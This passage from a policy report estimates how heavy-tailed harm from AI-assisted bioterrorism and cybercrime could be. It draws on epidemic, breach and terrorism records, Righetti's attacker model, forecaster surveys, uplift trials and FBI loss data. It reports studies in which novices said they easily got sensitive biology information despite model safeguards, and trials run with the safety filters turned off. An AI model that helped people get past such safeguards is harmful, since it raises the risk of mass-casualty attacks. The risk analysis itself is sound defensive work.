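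Corral's indices are lower than 0.62 partly because Corral fits a straight power law from the threshold upwards, while the generalised Pareto curve starts out flatter and reaches its final steepness only among epidemics that kill many millions.

Whether the tail is a power law or a lognormal matters less for ranking safeguards than it seems. Among epidemics that kill between 200,000 and 2 billion people, those that kill more than 20 million account for 85% of expected deaths under a power law with an index of 0.62 and 89% under Corral's lognormal. In the actual list, they account for 83% of deaths. The lognormal is also no more reassuring about an epidemic already under way. It implies that an epidemic that has killed a million people will kill 109 million on average by its end, while the 18 epidemics on record that reached a million averaged 21 million. Corral calls the 109 million exaggerated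 but warns against disregarding the risk from a lognormal tail.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a heavy tail. In the simplest models, an outbreak soon dies out if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, and can grow until it runs out of people if each infects more than one. If the average is exactly one, the total number of cases follows a power law with an index of 0.5. Corral suggests that real epidemics may stay near this point because a large outbreak leads people to take precautions, which push the average down towards one. The model is very crude, and Corral notes that extreme variation in how many people each patient infects would raise the index above 0.5.

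Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, avoid some of the problems with ancient sources by using only the last four centuries. They also use a different measure, intensity, which is deaths divided by world population and by the length of the epidemic. A disease that kills over decades, like AIDS, therefore counts as less intense than its total toll suggests, and their results do not translate directly into a tail index for deaths. They too find that probability falls slowly as intensity rises. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now occurs about once in 400 years, with a 95% interval of 332 to 489.

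That narrow interval describes only present conditions. In a conference abstract from the same year, Marani and colleagues found that the annual probability of such an epidemic had varied between 0.27% and 1.75% since 1600. They also expect environmental change to cause more diseases to spread from animals to people, which could triple the probability in the coming decades.

### Data breaches and other cyber losses

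Cyberattacks seldom kill anyone directly, so researchers measure them in stolen records or money. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) found a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal records lost per incident. The index was the same for organisations of different types and sizes.

They trace the index to the sizes of the organisations that hold the data, which follow a power law with an index of about 1. The largest possible loss grows roughly as the organisation's size to the power 1.3. Together these imply an index of about 0.77 (1 divided by 1.3), close to the measured value. On this account, the heavy tail comes from the sizes of the targets rather than from the attackers, and it will get heavier if data becomes concentrated in fewer organisations.

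Studies disagree about whether data breaches have become more severe. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy*, found that the tail index fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, meaning the tail grew heavier, with a ceiling of about 200 million records per breach. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, analysed a decade of American breaches and found no increase in size or frequency. They argued that a few enormous breaches had created the appearance of a trend, as can be expected when the tail is heavy. They also preferred a lognormal distribution to a power law.

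Much of the disagreement comes from what each team fitted. A curve fitted to all breaches depends mainly on the many small ones, while a power law fitted to the largest leaves them out. If the sizes are really lognormal, the index will change with the threshold, as it did for epidemics. The sources also differ, since a breach enters a public database only if someone discloses it. This can make a large difference. The ceiling of 200 million was estimated from data that ended two years after a 2013 breach at Yahoo, which the company later revealed had affected all 3 billion of its accounts.

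The number of stolen records is also a poor measure of harm. A breach of 100 million records probably does less than 100 times the damage of a breach of one million, because criminals can exploit only a limited number of identities. If damage grew as the number of records to the power 0.75, a tail index of 0.7 for records would become about 0.93 for damage. Eling and Wirfs (2019), in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, measured losses in money instead and modelled everyday and extreme losses separately, which fits the idea that different processes produce them.

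Counting cyber losses by event gives a heavier tail than counting them by company. In 2017 the malware NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. A database organised by company would list many separate losses of up to several hundred million dollars each, while an insurer with many affected clients would count a single event. Counting by event is the relevant method for a safeguard that would have stopped the malware at its source.

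### The records side by side

The records use different units, so the last column of the table compares them over the same relative range. It gives the share of expected harm from events more than 100 times as large as the smallest, with a ceiling on event size of 10,000 times the smallest. For a power law, this share is 100^(1−α) / [1 + 100^(1−α)], which is half when α = 1.

| Record | Study | Unit of harm | Tail index | Tail share |
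|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2007 | Clauset and Woodard | Deaths | 1.4 ± 0.1 | 14% |
| Global Terrorism Database, 1970–2007 | Clauset and Woodard | Deaths | 1.91 ± 0.22 | 1.5% |
| International attacks | Clauset and Woodard | Deaths | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 58% |
| Chemical and biological attacks | Clauset, Young and Gleditsch | Deaths and injuries | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 91% |
| Epidemics, power law | Cirillo and Taleb | Deaths | 0.62 (about 0.4 to 1.7) | 85% |
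| Epidemics, lognormal | Corral | Deaths | None | 89% |
| Data breaches to 2008 | Maillart and Sornette | Records | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 80% |
| Data breaches in 2015 | Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette | Records | 0.37 | 95% |
| Wars between states, 1823–2003 | Clauset | Battle deaths | 0.53 ± 0.07 | 90% |

The last row comes from *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018), which covers 95 wars. It shows that deliberate violence between states can have as heavy a tail as disease.

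In the worked example, the worst-case safeguard ranks higher when the tail share exceeds 20%. The tail share is below 20% in the main terrorism record and far above it in the records of epidemics, breaches and wars. Errors within a single record can also change an office's ranking, as the three sets of terrorist attacks show. But for most of the table, the choice of record determines the ranking, even allowing for standard errors.

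### Which record an AI-assisted attack resembles

A *reference class* is the set of past events that a forecaster treats as comparable to a future one. There is no record of AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks from which to estimate a tail, so an office has to estimate it from a reference class of other events.

The record of terrorist attacks is the natural choice of data if AI mainly helps people do what attackers already do. It covers real attempts to kill, including the attackers' mistakes and the effects of policing. Clauset and Woodard point out that the power law persisted for 40 years despite new weapons, the spread of suicide attacks and the disappearance of many terrorist groups. If none of that changed the tail much, a chatbot that explains how to build a bomb may not either. It would then lead to more attacks of every size without changing the tail share.

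The argument fails if AI makes new kinds of attack possible. Mohtadi and Murshid note that a forecast based on past frequencies gives a nuclear attack by terrorists a probability of zero, because there has never been one. The same reasoning would give zero for a pandemic started by terrorists. The record also comes from a time when few people had both the wish and the skill to kill thousands. If lack of skill kept the largest attacks rare, AI assistance would weaken that constraint.

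For a contagious pathogen, past epidemics are a better guide to harm than past attacks, and some estimates of harm from AI-assisted biological attacks use them. Once a disease is spreading, the number of deaths depends on how it passes between people and how they respond, and hardly at all on whether the first infection was deliberate. The mechanism Corral describes would apply whether or not the outbreak was deliberate.

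But the list includes only epidemics that killed at least 1,000 people, so it provides no evidence of how often an attempted release would kill that many. Most attempts might fail. An attacker would also choose the pathogen, perhaps for its ability to spread, so the resulting epidemics would not be a random sample of natural epidemics. Corral also doubts that much can be learned about modern epidemics from medieval plagues, because medicine and containment have improved. The list is best used to estimate how severe a successful release would be, with a separate estimate of how often releases succeed.

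Data breaches are the closest match for AI-assisted hacking. Software can attack many targets with little extra effort, and the damage depends on how much the targets hold, which is also the mechanism behind Maillart and Sornette's tail index. If AI lets a criminal who used to attack small firms attack large ones, the distribution of target sizes gives a rough idea of the resulting damage. Breach data is much less informative about attacks on hospitals or power grids, because the harm there comes from interrupted services, and counts of stolen records cannot be converted into deaths.

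An office can use a different record for each kind of attack: bombings for AI help with explosives, epidemics for AI help with pathogens, and breaches for AI help with hacking. This is more defensible than using one curve for everything, but the office then has to estimate how often each kind of attack will occur, and there is almost no record of pathogen attacks to base an estimate on.

An office that wants a single curve must decide how much weight to give each record, and even a small weight can change the ranking. Suppose it is 90% confident in the main terrorism record and gives the remaining 10% to the epidemic record. If both imply the same total harm, the expected tail share is 0.9 × 14% + 0.1 × 85%, or about 21%, just above the break-even value of 20%. If the epidemic record implies more total harm, a weight below 10% is enough.

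## Estimates of mass deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks

No terrorist is known to have caused a deadly epidemic, so estimates of deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks have to combine the record of natural epidemics with judgements about how many people could start an epidemic and how many would want to. Righetti (2025) attempts such an estimate in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. He considers only attacks in which one person or a very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. He excludes governments, larger organisations and agents that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax.

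### From potential attackers to deaths per year

The model multiplies six factors. The first four are the number of potential attackers, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles such as DNA screening and the police, and the share who would try in a given year. The fifth is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and the sixth is the number of deaths that follow. Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups. Where the table gives two values, the second assumes strong AI help with laboratory work and planning.

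| Factor | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford it | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would also get past practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

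(A summary table in the same work labels the third row as the share who would be caught. The totals come out right only if it is the share who would succeed.)

The evidence gets weaker further down the table. The number of graduates comes from education statistics. For laboratory success, Righetti had to choose between experts who thought even a specialist would struggle with an unfamiliar virus and experts who thought most novices could manage. He also assumes that half the attackers give up each time the required effort doubles, so only about 4% of those who put in one month would continue for two years. AI would have to speed up people who stop after three to six months, because few novices last longer.

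The last row is the least certain. Righetti compared would-be epidemic terrorists with people in past biological plots, presidential assassins, and believers in ideologies that might justify mass killing. His interval for PhDs runs from 0.03 to 3 per million, a hundredfold range, and he expects further research to narrow it less than the others.

For the fifth factor, he gives a release a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, with an interval of 10% to 40%. The result is an annual chance of 0.15%, or one epidemic about every 670 years. A model like this is almost impossible to check against history. He cites a count of nine deaths from all biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. If the annual chance had been 0.15% over those 50 years, the probability of no epidemic would have been 93%, and at 1.05% it would have been 59%.

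In the first AI scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete the laboratory work in a controlled trial by ten percentage points. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of security specialists judges satisfactory. Righetti assumes no new safeguards. He leaves the third row of the table unchanged because AI helps with planning, but the people it newly enables are less exceptional than those who could succeed without it, and these two effects roughly cancel.

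The annual chance of an epidemic then rises to 1.05%. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the people added belong to groups that are less likely to attack. Using the values in the table, further AI help reduces PhDs' share of the risk from about three-quarters to about a fifth.

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) found a similar shift in a more abstract model. It assumed that attackers' power follows a power law, so that a few are far more capable than the rest, and that an attacker must complete every step in a chain. When the chain has many steps, a successful attack is more likely to come from one of the few powerful attackers, even though weak ones are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak attackers become the more likely source. Because the power law describes attackers rather than death tolls,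 the model helps predict who would attack but not how many people would die.

Nearly half of the sevenfold increase depends on the assumption that better odds would lead more people to try. Without the doubling in the last row, the table's values imply an annual chance of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. One reviewer of the model considered including the doubling but decided that it was too speculative, and two others made the same point. Righetti's tests also show that ability and willingness multiply each other's effect. If nothing else changes, raising graduates' laboratory success to 10% keeps the model's estimate below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising their willingness to one per million keeps it below 33,000, but doing both takes it above 100,000.

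### Means and medians

The second scenario adds AI help with discovering viruses that could cause an epidemic. The next table gives the results for both scenarios, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | No further AI help | Laboratory work and planning | Virus discovery as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) | 981,000 |
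| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17–14.6%) |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 10 million (0.1–100 million) |
| Published deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,000–305,000) | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) |
| Chance × deaths per epidemic | 3,750 | 26,250 | 130,000 |

The last row is simple multiplication and does not appear in Righetti's work. It is roughly twice his published figures because those appear to be medians, although he calls them expected deaths. He ran the model many thousands of times with values drawn from each factor's range, and his charts mark the middle result. The figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, by contrast, is a mean.

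The difference matters because expected harm is a mean, and the worst few per cent of outcomes can raise the mean a great deal while hardly affecting the median. By the published figures, the first scenario adds 12,000 deaths a year. Righetti values these at about $100 billion, using $8.75 million per life. The products in the last row imply 22,500 additional deaths, worth almost $200 billion. The true means of his simulations are probably even higher, since the annual chance also looks like a median.

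### How deadly each epidemic would be

Righetti bases his estimate of a deliberate epidemic's severity on natural epidemics, relying heavily on the four centuries of data that Marani and colleagues compiled. His estimates range from about 100,000 deaths to 10 million, and the upper figure is somewhat below the toll of COVID-19. Two of his three main sources give deaths per year, so he assumes an epidemic lasts two years to calculate total deaths.

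Most of the estimates he compares imply a mean of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. Under the highest estimate, these epidemics, which are deadlier than almost any on record, account for at least three-quarters of the mean. The one exception is a study that covers only influenza pandemics and implies about 20 million deaths per event.

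In the model, additional deaths are proportional to this mean. Righetti does not publish totals for the other values, so the totals below are scaled from his 12,000 additional deaths.

| Mean deaths per epidemic | Basis | Additional deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | Lowest estimate without events above 100 million | 1,920 |
| 1.1 million | Highest estimate without events above 100 million | 5,280 |
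| 1 million | Lowest estimate with all events | 4,800 |
| 2.5 million | Righetti's choice | 12,000 |
| 4.5 million | Highest estimate with all events | 21,600 |
| 20 million | Influenza pandemics only | 96,000 |

Even without the influenza study, the choice of mean changes the benefit of a perfect safeguard elevenfold. In the earlier example with separate rare and common attacks, the frequent-harm safeguard prevented 300 deaths a year. A worst-case safeguard at the same price would match it by preventing 2.5% of the deaths AI adds if there are 12,000 of them, 16% if there are 1,920, and 1.4% if there are 21,600.

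The forecasters Righetti surveyed, especially biosecurity experts, thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than history suggests. He thinks this may mean that such a virus would be much harder to design. Attackers might also choose whichever virus is easiest to make, although people trying to cause harm should produce fewer of the mildest outbreaks.

A more serious problem for the first scenario is that the model assumes the same severity for attacks by every type of attacker. One reviewer expected molecular biologists with PhDs to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as people with only an undergraduate degree. If epidemics started by people without PhDs were 100 times less deadly than the model assumes, the additional deaths would fall by almost 90%, because people without PhDs carry out nearly all the additional attacks. AI would then have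 added many small epidemics and few large ones. Righetti suggests that later work should vary severity by type of attacker.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a distribution of biological attacks that has a tail index of 0.5 and extends to human extinction, so the largest attacks necessarily dominate the total harm. About one attack in 70,000 would harm more than 5 billion people, compared with one in 6 million if the index were 0.7. The index was estimated at 0.5 ± 0.2 from a record of 19 chemical and biological attacks, which can hardly distinguish 0.5 from 0.7.

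Righetti's range for existing viruses stops at 10 million deaths, so his baseline gives little weight to the deadlier outcomes that determine Millett and Snyder-Beattie's results. Someone who finds their probabilities for those outcomes plausible should consider his estimates low, and probably far too low if future generations count.

### More attacks or deadlier ones

In the first scenario, AI makes epidemics of every size seven times as likely, which leaves the tail share unchanged. In the second, Righetti raises the mean number of deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million and the upper end of the range tenfold, to 100 million, while the lower end stays at 100,000. The chance that a release becomes an epidemic also rises, from 20% to 30%, but the annual chance of an epidemic is only about a quarter higher than in the first scenario. Nearly all of the increase from 14,000 to 52,000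 deaths therefore comes from deadlier epidemics, and the tail of the severity distribution becomes heavier.

Controls that stop novices from getting laboratory help from AI would reduce the number of attacks, while controls on AI help with finding new viruses would reduce how deadly the worst attacks are. For an office that cares mainly about the far tail, controls on finding new viruses could be more valuable, even if they affect only a few skilled people.

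Several reviewers doubted that severity would rise so much. One asked how a virus similar to the one that causes COVID-19 could kill two and a half times as many people if governments responded as they did before. Another pointed out that scientists might develop a vaccine faster if they knew the virus's genetic sequence from the start. These are good objections to a fourfold increase in the mean, but they are weaker against the top of the range, where the virus would be unlike anything vaccines and health systems have faced.

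The two kinds of uplift may also become harder to separate. Specialised AI tools for biology mainly help people with training, who are also the most able to make an attack deadlier. But according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, AI agents may soon run these tools for ordinary users and explain the results in plain language. The article adds that most of the tools are open source and lack safeguards. It argues that the danger depends on whom the tools help most, since a typical American mass shooter has no particular expertise or resources.

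### What other forecasters expect

Six subject experts and five *superforecasters* (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. The group's median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% (0.01–1%) without further AI help to 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) in the first scenario. Estimated deaths rose from 2,000 a year (100–68,000) to 8,000 (550–250,000).

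The experts' median estimate rose from 5,000 deaths a year (58–237,000) to only 7,000 (500–550,000) in the first scenario. With virus discovery added, it rose to 68,000 (3,000–1.1 million), which is higher than Righetti's estimate. The first scenario therefore adds 12,000 deaths a year by Righetti's figures, 6,000 by the whole group's and 2,000 by the experts'. Subtracting medians is a crude measure, but a sixfold disagreement is large enough to affect a budget.

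The similar totals without further AI help are weak confirmation, because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning and numbers. Individual reviewers also disagreed so much that some of their 90% intervals did not overlap. Uncertainty grew at each stage of the model, from about one order of magnitude for the number of potential attackers to two for the chance of an epidemic and three for deaths.

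In a larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters who had not seen the model to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. According to the survey's announcement, *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, AI models had already reached some of these capabilities by the time the results came out. A later section covers the respondents' estimates of how far safeguards would lower the risk.

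The survey's figures are higher than Righetti's partly because they include laboratory accidents and attacks by any kind of group. They also provide little information about the tail. An additional 1.2 percentage points of annual risk adds just over 1,200 expected deaths a year if every such epidemic kills just over 100,000 people, but 30,000 if the average epidemic kills 2.5 million. The survey alone is not enough to determine which estimate is closer.

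### Evidence from trials with novices

All these forecasts depend on AI helping people with difficult practical work. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues assess AI's abilities against the whole chain of steps that a biological attack requires. Righetti lists them among those who find the danger speculative. Two trials published in February 2026 give this doubt some support, though only for laboratory work.

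*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63–6.87), and they beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The AI models often did better alone than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not get all the help available. Nearly 90% of these novices reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

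In a real laboratory the effect was much smaller. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model making a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with the filters that normally block dangerous requests turned off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group. With only nine successes in total, this difference could easily be chance.

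Across all the tasks, AI appears to have helped a little. Hong and colleagues estimated that it makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%) and got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. But the models often gave wrong answers on the parts that required analysing genetic sequences, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

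The trial also provides direct evidence on the threshold in Righetti's first scenario, an increase of ten percentage points in laboratory success. (Righetti was one of the trial's senior authors.) The 95% interval for completing the core tasks includes a true success rate for the AI group of up to 2.62 times the other group's, or about 17%, which is almost 11 points higher. The trial alone therefore does not quite rule out an increase of ten points, but it makes one look unlikely for models from mid-2025, especially since the scenario involves a harder virus, although it also allows three months instead of the trial's eight weeks.

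AI models have improved greatly since then, and novices are only part of the risk. In the risk model, PhDs also become twice as likely to succeed in the laboratory. Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview found that biologists with PhDs wrote considerably better plans for catastrophic scenarios with its help than with the internet alone, but none of the plans was fully workable. Written plans are much weaker evidence than laboratory work, as the contrast between the two novice trials shows.

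In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of the laboratory trial. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. Virologists were the furthest off, predicting 40% and 30%, while superforecasters predicted 16% and 8%. If experts overestimate what novices can do in a laboratory, risk estimates based on their judgement may also be too high.

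Learning the trial's results changed the forecasters' view of the overall danger only slightly. Before the trial, their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was 0.3%. Among the 65 who answered again, the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's results best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. The median estimate was 0.7%, rising to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. The forecasters therefore thought a fivefold increase in novices' success would roughly double the risk. In Righetti's model, an elevenfold increase among graduates, together with his other changes, makes the risk seven times as high. Part of the gap comes from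 the different questions, because the forecasters had to include accidents in professional laboratories, and AI help for novices would do little to change that risk.

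## Estimates of frequent harm from AI-assisted crime and violence

Criminals commit fraud, extortion and hacking every day, so estimates of frequent harm can start from actual losses. AI-assisted biological attacks, by contrast, have only been forecast. The loss figures are rough because most victims never report what they lost and few can tell whether the criminals used AI.

### The total cost of cybercrime

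Published estimates of what cybercrime costs the world each year run from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines 27 of them before making its own. It gives little credence to the highest, $22.5 trillion, or about 22% of the world economy. That estimate takes losses from a database of unusually severe incidents and assumes that every business in an industry loses the same share of its revenue.

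Their own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals lose about $200 billion of this. Businesses and public bodies lose another $200 billion, including the cost of repairs, and spend a further $100 billion on prevention.

The business figure starts from a British government survey in which 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year. Of these, 16% suffered actual harm, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. The average across all businesses is about $726. Lukosiute and colleagues triple this to allow for victims' other incidents, then scale it up to the British public sector and the world economy.

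Lukosiute and colleagues tripled the cost of each victim's worst incident to estimate its annual loss, but the multiplier is a guess. If the worst incident were each victim's only loss, the world total for businesses and public bodies would be about $60 billion. If a typical victim suffered roughly 20 equally bad attacks a year, the total would be about $1.2 trillion. They chose a multiplier near the low end because they expect a few large losses to dominate, so that the worst incident makes up much of a victim's annual total. This heavy tail makes even frequent harm hard to measure, because it makes the survey's average unreliable. Fewer than 80 large businesses gave cost data, and the result may depend on whether one giant employer was among them.

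The figure for individuals comes from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, who lost an average of $49 a year to six types of crime. Those six types then made up 30% of cybercrime against individuals, so Lukosiute and colleagues divide the average by 30% and scale up the result. But they report that the share had fallen to 14% by 2024. Dividing by 14% would put individual losses at about $440 billion and the overall total at about $740 billion, still inside their interval.

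The estimate leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and victims' distress. It includes $100 billion spent on prevention, most of which firms would probably keep spending if attacks became somewhat rarer. The harm a safeguard could reduce is therefore closer to $400 billion. Anterola and colleagues use the $500 billion figure only as a guide to the order of magnitude.

No single cyber event on record is large compared with this annual total. The 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak cost $10 billion by a high estimate, or 2% of a year's losses. Although the sizes of data breaches have a very heavy tail, most of the money that researchers have counted was lost to much smaller crimes.

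### Crime that involves AI and harm that AI adds

The $500 billion is the cost of all cybercrime, but a comparison of AI safeguards needs only the part that AI adds. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) comes closest to an official count of AI's role. It covers complaints made to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before. Of these complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million.

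| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support scams | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |
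| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

In a business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to get a payment. Investment scams account for most of the AI-related losses. Scammers use AI to generate thousands of different conversations with potential victims and to fake celebrity endorsements.

The zero for ransomware means little because it comes from only 16 complaints, and the FBI warns that its ransomware figures are artificially low. Some victims report no amount, and the figures usually omit lost business. The complaints provide useful evidence about AI in fraud but almost none about AI in hacking.

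The $893 million figure could overstate or understate the harm that AI adds. Many victims do not realise that a scammer used AI, as the FBI points out, but some scammers who used AI would have stolen the same money with scripts written by people. Victims also fail to report most crimes. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) describes an attempt by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, to correct for this underreporting. The correction raises total American losses for 2025 about sevenfold, to $148 billion, and puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. It does not account for reported crimes in which the victim failed to notice the AI.

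If AI played a part in 4.3% of the $400 billion lost worldwide each year, that would be about $17 billion. If victims recognise AI in only one case in five, the figure would be $86 billion. The harm that AI adds is an unknown fraction of either number.

For comparison, at the US Department of Transportation's current value of a statistical life, the 12,000 additional deaths a year in Righetti's first biological scenario represent a loss of about $170 billion, and the 2,000 implied by the expert reviewers' estimates represent about $28 billion. To do as much harm, AI would have to raise the $500 billion cost of cybercrime by 34% in the first case and 6% in the second. The $17 billion is less than either loss, even if AI caused all of it.

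Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 20% rise in cybercrime losses would add $100 billion a year, and think criminals could plausibly cause it just by using AI to do familiar things more efficiently. Nobody could confirm such a rise from the totals, because their 90% interval spans a factor of ten and definitions of cybercrime keep changing. AI also helps defenders, so it could even reduce losses overall, although small firms, hospitals and poorer countries may benefit less. Lukosiute and colleagues recommend looking for more direct signs, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in how many people scam operations employ.

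### SaferAI's nine risk models

Another approach is to estimate AI's effect on each part of an attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) do this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a paper for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They use the four factors from the companion paper discussed at the start: number of attackers, attempts per attacker, probability of success and damage per success. Their nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The others are data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

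As in that paper, they estimate each factor first without AI and then with it. To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, they divide it into steps, using a standard catalogue of 14 hacking tactics, and multiply the probabilities of completing each step. They define the AI system's ability by which problems it can solve in two tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws.

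Human experts made the estimates for ransomware against small firms in a *Delphi study*, in which participants give their views separately, discuss them and then revise them. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to provide 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too long, so they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. One human specialist checked the model's answers for implausible values.

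A computer simulation then combined the estimates. In each run, it picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. Many runs give a distribution of expected annual losses, and Murray and colleagues compare its mean with the mean without AI.

With AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios, so the models do not show a general tendency for AI to produce mainly more attacks or mainly more damaging ones.

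In the remaining two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, expected losses fell, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. They also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the skewed ones in the estimates without AI. Cutting off the upper end of a skewed range lowers its mean, so some of the apparent fall comes from the method.

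Both groups assessed only one scenario in common, and comparing their estimates suggests that the simulated experts were too cautious. Their probability estimates were close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total losses, more than ten times as large in some comparisons. The human experts' distribution was so skewed that its mean lay above the middle half of the simulated results.

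Murray and colleagues say their method handles rare, extreme damage poorly. They ask experts for a range around the mean, and few people can judge intuitively how likely or how bad an extreme event would be. The researchers expect damage per attack to have a fat tail that contributes substantially to expected harm, and recommend modelling that tail separately.

The formula they use for quantities makes the problem worse. It takes a lowest, a most likely and a highest possible value for each quantity, and calculates the mean as the lowest, plus four times the most likely, plus the highest, all divided by six. Suppose damage per attack is at least $100,000, most likely $1 million and at most $10 million. The mean is then $2.35 million. If the true maximum is $100 million, the mean is $17.35 million, even with the same most likely value. Anything above the chosen maximum has a probability of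 zero. The models can therefore help to compare common attacks, but not to estimate how much of the harm lies in the tail.

The models also assume that attackers get past every safeguard on the AI system and that defenders do not respond, and both assumptions raise the estimates. Neither test measures skill at deceiving people, so the largest increase, for phishing, is an extrapolation from tests of hacking. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their nine scenarios do not cover all cybercrime, so multiplying their results by $500 billion would not give AI's share. The AI systems they considered are also more than a year old, and AI has become much better at hacking since then.

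### Shootings and bombings

A few people who carried out conventional attacks are known to have used chatbots beforehand. On 1 January 2025, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion and was the only person who died. Seven others had minor injuries. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and fireworks. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's answers repeated information already public on the internet and included warnings.

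In May 2025 a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. Federal investigators said in a court filing that he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. An accomplice had supplied him with large amounts of chemicals, which probably helped him more than the AI program did.

The evidence of practical help is stronger for the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people and wounded six. Florida's attorney general said a year later that ChatGPT had advised the accused gunman on weapons and ammunition, and on when and where the campus would be most crowded. OpenAI replied that the answers were factual and widely available, and that ChatGPT had not encouraged a crime.

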